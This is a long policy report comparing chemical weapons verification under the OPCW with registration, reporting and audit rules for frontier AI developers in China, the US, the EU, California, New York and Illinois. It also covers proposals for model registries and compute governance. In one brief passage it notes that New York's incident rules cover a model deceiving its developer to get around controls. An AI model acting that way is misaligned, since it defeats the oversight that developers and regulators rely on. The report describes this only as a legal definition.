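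The OPCW publishes these results only as totals, without naming the plants or countries behind the 11 issues, and the inspection reports are usually confidential. So outsiders can't tell whether an issue was a forgotten plant or an unexplained drum of chemicals. A confirmed violation would probably become known because it would go to the governments on the Executive Council, but a doubt that a state settled quietly with the inspectors might not.

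### Weapons made outside the declared industry

States and armed groups have made and used chemical weapons since 1997. None of the known cases came to light through a routine inspection of a commercial plant.

Syria is the largest case of an incomplete declaration. It joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the arsenal it declared. By the end of 2024, OPCW staff had raised 26 issues with the declaration and considered only 7 resolved. In response to their questions, the government amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research and development sites, work on six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

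The OPCW also inspected two state research sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, under special terms that the Executive Council set in 2016. Inspectors were to visit each site twice a year, take samples and have access to every room, far more than they can do at an OCPF. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah. By November 2024, after eight more rounds of inspections, Syrian officials still had not given them enough information to close the matter.

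The search widened after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that information gathered since then suggests more than 100 further sites may be linked to the weapons programme, compared with 26 known before. By March 2026 OPCW teams had visited about 20 locations, interviewed experts from the old programme and received more than 50,000 pages of documents from the new authorities.

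Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a visit to a military base near Aleppo, where former weapons experts had reported 75 undeclared cylinders. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials told them the next day that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

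In May 2026 another team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs of the type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and rockets of the type fired at Ghouta. At the UN Security Council, France said the find was only the beginning, and Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*. Hammoud (2026) reported in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* that by September Syria was working with the inspectors to destroy the weapons.

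Routine industry inspections could hardly have found any of this, because Syria would not have listed a secret military site as a commercial plant. Syria's weapons declaration was still useful because it gave the OPCW specific claims to check, and OPCW staff reported for more than a decade that the declaration was incomplete. They couldn't establish the full extent of the programme without access to the sites and to people willing to talk.

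Chlorine presents a different problem, because making it is lawful and the crime lies in using it as a weapon. On 1 October 2016 a helicopter under the control of Syrian government forces dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people, according to the OPCW's investigators. OPCW fact-finders had earlier identified it as an industrial chlorine cylinder. A plant that makes only chlorine has no duty to declare under Article VI, and even if it had one, an inspector would have seen a lawful product in a standard container. Tear gas is also lawful to hold, and 137 states declare that they have it, but the Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare. OPCW teams have confirmed its presence in battlefield samples from Ukraine.

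A small laboratory can make enough poison for a murder, so the thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes are irrelevant to assassinations. The Convention's stricter rules for Schedule 1 laboratories don't help either if a state hides the laboratory. In 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. A discarded bottle of it later killed a woman in nearby Amesbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This frog toxin can also be made in a laboratory, and it is on no schedule. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

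Armed groups don't file declarations. OPCW investigators concluded that the Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) had probably fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, at least 11 with symptoms consistent with mustard exposure. ISIL made its mustard in territory it held, where no National Authority was collecting declarations and no inspection team could have worked safely.

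Before the Convention entered into force, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo showed how a small producer could escape such a system. It released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than 20 people. The sect bought its supplies through front companies and built a plant at its compound. It planned to make tonnes of sarin but produced only kilograms.

If the Convention had applied, the sect's plant would have been illegal at any output. But nobody would have declared it, and buying Schedule 3 chemicals from a domestic supplier creates no duty to declare. Lower tonnage thresholds would have made more honest firms declare, but the sect still would not have. A suspicious supplier or the police had a better chance of exposing the plant, and neighbours had complained of fumes in 1994. The OPCW (2026) says it is preparing "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help small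 and medium-sized firms check who is buying their chemicals.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The Convention's remedy for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. No state has ever requested one. OPCW staff keep training for them, and the agenda for the Council's July 2025 session included a report on readiness.

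The risks to the accuser probably explain this. A request is an open accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent and the accuser has damaged relations for no gain. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to send the team to the right building. The voting rule is not the reason, since an accused state would struggle to find 31 allies.

An inspection could fail to confirm even a correct accusation. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Together that makes five days, the same as the minimum notice for an OCPF inspection. That is enough time to move drums and papers, though probably not to remove every trace of a chemical from pipes and drains. The host may also use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

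States have also had less confrontational options. Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which poison had been used in Salisbury instead of asking to inspect a laboratory in Russia. Ukraine has received three technical assistance visits. Both countries could present evidence from their own territory. For Syria, the Executive Council ordered special inspections.

It is also unclear what a challenge inspection would achieve if the accused state blocked it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But punishing the violation may depend on the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, including Russia, have vetoes. Member states suspended Syria's rights under the Convention in 2021 without a challenge inspection.

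The Secretariat can't make up for governments' reluctance. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war were a serious concern, but that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action. His staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some governments, but the threat is presumably less credible after almost three decades without one.

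### Do routine inspections detect cheating?

Supporters of routine inspections can argue that the inspections detect cheating, deter it, or mainly build habits of reporting and lawmaking. Each claim needs different evidence.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared activities and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Routine inspections under the Convention check declared activities, and they detect wrong product codes, missing information and sites that shouldn't be on the list. There is no public evidence that they have detected weapons production at an ordinary plant. There may have been none to find, or inspectors may have missed it.

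The long run of clean results is good evidence against widespread cheating only if inspectors are good at spotting it. Suppose that one declared site in every 1,000 hid banned work and that the OPCW chose sites at random. If inspectors always recognised a violation, the chance of finding none in the 4,891 industry inspections up to August 2025 would be less than 1 per cent. If they recognised only one violation in ten, the chance would be about 61 per cent. Nobody has published a test in which a plant hid a staged violation and inspectors tried to find it, so their success rate is unknown.

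### Do they deter it?

An inspection system can deter cheating without ever catching anyone. A site with a 3 per cent chance of a visit each year has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one visit over ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

That figure is only the chance of a visit. A cheat's chance of getting caught also depends on how likely a visit is to uncover the violation. The table combines the two for a site that breaks the rules for ten years. It assumes that the yearly chance of a visit stays the same and that each visit is an independent test.

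| Yearly chance of a visit | Caught within ten years if every visit reveals the violation | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the most a country with 1,000 declared sites can average) | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 3% (the average OCPF) | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% (the most a country with 20 declared sites can average) | 89% | 65% | 18% |

A cheat who weighed only expected gains and losses would be deterred at 26 per cent if the loss from getting caught were about four times the gain from cheating. At 3 per cent, the loss would have to be about 34 times the gain. Exposure as a maker of chemical weapons might well be that damaging for a company, which would lose its business and whose managers could go to prison. A government that expects its allies to protect it may think it has less to lose.

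The table is also based on ten years of cheating, but a weapons programme may need a plant only briefly. If a plant made a banned chemical for three months and then went back to pesticides, the chance of an inspection in that time would be under 1 per cent. Inspectors who came later would have to rely on residues, odd equipment or gaps in the records. The yearly chance of inspection may also fall. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's inspections.

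A government can also avoid random inspection altogether by putting its weapons work at a site it does not declare. This limits the case that inspections deter weapons work, but they may still make it more expensive and easier for foreign intelligence agencies to notice. A government that fears inspectors at its commercial plants has to build, equip and supply a separate site and keep its workers quiet.

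Such a government would also lose the ability to disguise weapons work as ordinary chemical production, as Iraq did in the 1980s when it ran its chemical weapons programme under the name of a state pesticide enterprise. No known programme since 1997 has used a declared commercial plant, which is what one would expect if inspections pushed weapons work elsewhere. But Syria's army and Russia's laboratories might have kept the work to themselves even without inspections, so this is only weak evidence of deterrence.

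### Reporting habits and national law

The effect on governments' routines is easier to document. In 2024, 96 per cent of the states with OCPFs updated their lists at least in part. Inspectors, much like auditors, recommend better information after more than half of their visits, which should make the next declaration more accurate.

Progress on national law has been slower. By early 2026, 131 of the 193 member states had reported laws covering all the basic measures the OPCW asks for. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and the other 26 either had no such law or had told the OPCW nothing about it. The police need these laws to prosecute a group such as Aum Shinrikyo for making a weapon before anyone uses it.

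Inspections did little to bring about these laws. The 200 industry inspections in 2025 took place in only 39 states, and a country with no declarable plants may never see an inspector. There the OPCW relies on training and help with drafting. The Marshall Islands, for example, sent a delegation to The Hague in July 2025 and adopted its law that September. The United States passed its law in 1998, before inspections of ordinary plants had begun, because the treaty required declarations. The duty to declare probably had more influence than inspections, though inspections give a government with a chemical industry a reason to keep its records in order.

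### Smaller plants and remote laboratories

New production methods could make the declared industry harder to oversee. In a continuous-flow plant, chemicals react while moving through narrow tubes or channels, instead of in a large vessel that workers fill and empty for each batch. The equipment can run day and night, so a small unit can produce a lot over a year. Producing 30 tonnes a year requires only about 3.4 kilograms an hour, and 200 tonnes requires about 23.

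A flow plant whose output exceeds the Convention's thresholds has the same duties as any other plant, but it is difficult to recognise. A National Authority searching for chemical works might overlook a unit the size of a room, and inspectors would learn less from the number and size of a site's reactors. A unit that ran for only a few weeks could stay far below the thresholds. Its operators would still need raw materials, trained staff and some way to dispose of waste, so purchases and waste records may become better clues than the size of the plant.

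AI could change who can design a dangerous chemical. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by 15 experts who advise its Scientific Advisory Board, describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. A predicted molecule is still far from a weapon because someone has to make it, which the experts say has historically required practical experience as well as materials and equipment. They warn that AI planning tools and automated laboratories could reduce the need for that experience.

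Some of these laboratories already take orders over the internet. The experts cite a count of 15 organisations that run "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments for distant customers. A customer may never buy a chemical or own any equipment, so authorities that monitor purchases would miss some of this work. The experts recommend that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and develop indicators of misuse, such as unusual queries or anonymous access for sensitive work. They acknowledge that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

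### What the OPCW's advisers recommend for verification

Many of the experts' recommendations on verification concern the OPCW's paperwork. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use non-standard formats, including print and handwriting, and staff have to type in the data. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. After almost 30 years of filings, the Secretariat therefore lacks the structured data it needs to search properly for trends and inconsistencies.

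The experts want an AI system that converts old and new declarations into searchable text, extracts the data and stores them securely. It would keep each document exactly as the state submitted it, including any mistakes, and specialists would check the extracted data. The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is developing similar tools, on computers cut off from outside networks, for nuclear reports.

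They also recommend that the OPCW:

- look for other uses of AI in verification, such as spotting anomalies in declarations and analysing satellite images and other public information;
- test AI models that help identify chemicals from instrument readings;
- use AI to search for toxic relatives of known warfare agents, and for ways of making such agents from unscheduled chemicals, so that it can find blind spots in the schedules.

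Faster comparison of declarations would help most with the trade mismatches, which staff now have to trace among hundreds of transfers. It would help less with OCPFs, whose declarations contain little to compare, and it would not find undeclared plants, because they are not in the database. The Secretariat might find those by comparing public information, such as company registers, product catalogues and satellite images, with a state's list and asking about plants that seem to be missing. Some governments would probably object, because this would move the Secretariat beyond checking their declarations and towards investigating omissions.

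The experts propose starting with a pilot on a small set of declarations, under close human supervision. In March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet adopted their report, and the Director-General had not yet endorsed it.

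## Registration and reporting duties for AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No treaty requires states to declare their AI developers, but several governments already require some developers to register, notify a regulator or report on what they have trained. Most of these rules select developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, much as the Convention selects chemical plants by yearly tonnage.

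### China

China's registration rules came first. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm and includes a self-assessment. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, extend this duty to chatbots and similar services available to the public in mainland China, and add a security assessment. Neither set of rules mentions compute. The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024.

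The duty depends on the model's audience rather than its size. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public as a chatbot must file with the regulator, though an app that only calls a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration. A laboratory that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house doesn't have to file. In practice, companies wait for clearance before they launch, so the filing works more like a licence than a declaration.

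### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. This gave the government a second way to find developers, because training a model of that size requires that kind of hardware.

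The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development. Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress because an executive order had imposed it, whereas the American duty to declare chemical plants rests on an Act of Congress.

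### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission published guidelines two weeks earlier on who counts as a provider. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The provider must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It doesn't routinely send the technical documentation to the Commission, but the Commission can ask for it.

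The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

Providers of open-weight models are exempt from supplying the technical documentation and the information for other firms, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model without commercial restrictions. The provider also can't charge for commercial use or collect users' personal data in return for access, except for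 security. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a model above 10²⁵ FLOP still has to notify the Commission.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification makes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original provider doesn't become the provider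 of a new model by modifying its own, because the guidelines treat all its later training as part of the same model's life.

The one-third threshold is very high for fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. By that rule, a developer who trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A firm that then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

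A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, so the documentation covers the added compute and data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the exception is a systemic-risk model, whose modifier takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notification. Because the threshold is only "indicative", the Commission can treat a smaller change as significant, such as one that removes a model's safeguards. But a small fine-tuner has little reason to volunteer for these duties.

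### California, New York and Illinois

With no federal duty in place, American states wrote their own. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarizes its main terms. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and a "large" one also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, but California has no registration form.

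New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large AI developers to register with the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, though she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it adopts California's two thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) covers the launch of the state's registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

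The registration form is short. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's disclosure statement gives:

- its name and any other names it trades under;
- the addresses of its main place of business and its New York offices;
- its significant owners, meaning holders of 5 per cent or more if the company is private and 50 per cent or more if it is publicly traded;
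- three people whom officials can contact.

The list doesn't include the company's models, how much compute they took or whether anyone can download their weights. The office that runs the register can ask for more information, but the statute itself creates a register of companies. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or a model changes hands, and they share the office's running costs.

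Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report on its website when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. They also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadline for the confidential summary as 30 days after each quarter ends.

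Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. A company that ignored the register for a year would owe $365,000 plus its share of the costs, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that qualifies it as a large developer. The public list of registered developers may therefore do more than the fine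 to make companies register, since anyone can see which well-known companies are missing.

Illinois went furthest on checking developers. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in May 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same $500 million threshold and, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit.

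The developer sends the audit report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency and publishes a redacted version, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company's procedures meet the law's framework requirements, so a company could pass even if its model were dangerous. Unlike a chemical firm inspected by the OPCW, the company also chooses and pays its auditor.

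| Rule | Who must file | Threshold | What they file | Who sees it | What check follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 and 2023 | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | No compute figure | Description of the service, self-assessment, security assessment | Internet regulator; the public sees the names | Regulator's review, in practice before launch |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Companies training or planning very large models; owners of large clusters | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Training plans, security measures, test results | Commerce Department | No inspections or audits |
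| EU AI Act, model duties from August 2025 | Providers of systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification; documents on request | European Commission | Commission can demand documents, test the model and impose fines |
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million revenue for large ones | Incident reports; published risk framework | Office of Emergency Services; the public sees the framework | Civil penalties, no audit |
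| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers register; all frontier developers report incidents | Same as California | Disclosure statement, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public sees the names and frameworks | Review of incident reports, civil penalties, no audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Mainly large developers | Same as California | Disclosure statement, incident reports, audit reports from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public sees redacted audits | Yearly independent audit, civil penalties |

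A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This may provide some outside checking, but the act gives officials no right to enter a developer's premises or examine a model.

### The fight over a federal rule

Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations. One clause would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws do. On 19 November Trahan released a summary that makes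 the clause a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Senate draft goes further and would both let the federal government stop a release and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president can't cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't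 passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Who stays outside

All the American rules start at 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models that reach this threshold now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York's register will therefore probably be very short at first.

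There are far more modified models. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it said that developers had already put more than 100,000 derivatives of its open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face, a large hosting site. This is the company's own count for one family of models, it is well over a year old, and many of the derivatives are probably compressed copies or abandoned experiments. If only one in a hundred were serious work, that would still be 1,000 models, more than 30 for every model that the projection puts above the American threshold in 2027. Almost none of their makers would have used a third of Qwen's training compute, so the European rule would not cover them either.

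New York's law is more naturally read as covering fine-tuners only if their own compute reaches 10²⁶ operations, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. However, the law also counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that provision could cover anyone who does a small amount of fine-tuning on a model already above the compute threshold. National Law Review says only that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment. Most fine-tuners would not have to register under either reading, because their annual revenue is far below the $500 million threshold.

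The original developer must report critical incidents involving its models, which may include incidents where others were running the weights, and the statute doesn't exclude copies that others have altered. In her signing memorandum of December 2025, Hochul expected that a developer reporting on an altered copy could state the limits of its knowledge, but the final text has no such clause. A company that has released its weights can't see who is running them and may first hear of an incident from the news.

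Hosting sites don't have to file either. New York's law puts its duties on developers, meaning those who train a model. Its definition of "deploy", making a frontier model available to others for use, modification or copying, covers what hosting sites do, but deploying a model doesn't make a site a developer. The European Act likewise puts its duties on providers, who develop a model or have it developed and place it on the market. Hosting sites are best placed to count derivative models, but these laws don't require them to report the number.

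New York's register also leaves out developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, is below $500 million. Such a developer must still publish the basic report and disclose incidents if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the law's million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, so it would risk little by not complying. This gap matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its models away may earn very little from them.

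The laws formally cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based. The European Act requires most providers outside the Union to appoint a representative there. A company that wants to keep selling to New Yorkers or Europeans has reason to comply. A foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and has no office, customers or money in the state can probably ignore a fine, and its model remains available whether or not it pays.

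### The 2024 proposal for a national registry

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that each country keep a registry of models rather than companies. A developer would enter a model before releasing it to the public. The entry would cover:

- the developer, what the model does, and whether it is open source;
- its size in parameters, its broad architecture, and the compute, hardware and data that went into it;
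- how the developer protects the model's key components;
- the results of any tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. To save paperwork, they could group related models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. The threshold for registration would be just above the models that existed in September 2024, so nobody would have to register those.

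McKernon and colleagues argue that other industries already accept registration. They cite American registers of food factories, medical devices and products containing nuclear material, as well as REACH, the European chemicals regulation. REACH makes suppliers register substances they manufacture or import in amounts above one tonne a year, a far lower threshold than the Convention's 30 and 200 tonnes. McKernon and colleagues add that a registry would help officials find the company responsible when something goes wrong and give lawmakers better information for writing later rules.

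Businesses that use frontier models would have to check that the models are registered, so an unregistered developer would lose sales. Developers would also face fines set as a percentage of their turnover, which would hurt a large company far more than New York's fine of $1,000 a day.

Some people fear that a registry is the first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues' proposal rules out licences and mandatory standards, and would mainly collect information that developers already have. But they also want the registry to make new regulation possible, so developers who oppose regulation have a reason to oppose the registry too. Industry's public campaign has been about state AI laws in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate that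 depends on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. A national registry would at least spare developers from filing different forms in several states.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If the projections are right, more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2030, up from a few, and many of them will be ordinary by then. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a model below the threshold may match one that was above it a few years earlier. Officials could adjust the threshold, but they would have to keep raising it to address the first problem and lowering it to address the second.

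A database describing the architecture, data and security of every leading model would be worth stealing. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run it, keep it confidential and secure, and outsource as little of the work as possible. New York's form carries much less risk because it collects so little, but it also gives officials much less information.

The customer check is weaker for open-weight models. A bank that buys access to a model can ask whether the model is registered, and a regulator can ask the bank. Someone who downloads weights to a home computer has no supplier to ask, and nobody checks on them. Grouping models into families makes checking harder still, because a developer can describe its own variants but not the thousands that other people have made from them. To cover those, a government would have to find the people who made them or ask the hosting sites.

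## Could model developers and fine-tuners be registered in the same way?

A government could copy the Convention's short forms and sampled checks for AI without much difficulty, but the tonnage thresholds are harder. They work for chemicals because a country that wants an arsenal needs tonnes of material and a plant to make it in, whereas someone who wants a dangerous AI model may only need to download one and spend a few hours changing it.

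### What researchers have taken from the Convention

Researchers who use the Convention as a model for AI mostly want to oversee very large training runs and the chips used for them. They say much less about fine-tuners.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare the OPCW with four other security arrangements and conclude that inspections are essential. They cite, among other evidence, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to it and still ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which came to light only when scientists defected. Wasil and colleagues also warn that the OPCW relies on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and that an AI body would have to adapt to rapid technical change. They partly credit challenge inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention's effectiveness,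 which is generous because no state has ever requested one.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a companion paper by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), describes what inspectors might do. At a data centre, they would compare the chips' identifying numbers with a declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs. At a developer's offices, they would review code, check that the firm had properly tested its models, and interview staff. The paper also lists ways to cheat, such as doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer.

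*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size. The proposal copies several parts of the Convention. States would declare data centres much as they now declare chemical plants, a global register would track AI chips as the schedules track precursors, and states could demand challenge inspections of suspect facilities. The paper accepts that the Convention has struggled with powerful and uncooperative states. It also says that the Convention's checks make it difficult to hide a weapons programme, which is hard to reconcile with the number of undeclared sites in Syria.

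Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant on-chip counters that measure training compute, are the least developed. They might take up to four years to build and another four to spread widely. Ansari treats the Convention as one precedent among several and draws more on nuclear inspections and on banks' duty to check their customers.

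The proposal closest to the OPCW comes from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a group at Uppsala University who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties after a research workshop in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* proposes a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. It would send inspectors when it detected something unusual, when a state asked, or on routine visits to the most important facilities. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would fix a weakness in the Convention, but it requires reliable monitoring, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing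 for AI training.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller projects can continue without intrusion. This limit is reasonable if the worry is a rival state's most advanced model, but it means the scheme would not cover a fine-tuner who alters a model that is already public.

### What to declare

The Convention registers plant sites, and AI has several possible equivalents.

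| Unit | How it resembles a plant site | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | It is large, costly and fixed, and uses a lot of power | The owner may rent it to many customers without knowing what they train |
| Training run | It has a measurable size, like a year's output | It ends after weeks or months, and a developer can split it between data centres |
| Developer | It usually has an address, staff and records | It may be one person, who can move abroad and take the model along |
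| Host | It is a known business that can list what it stores | It did not make the models and may know little about them |

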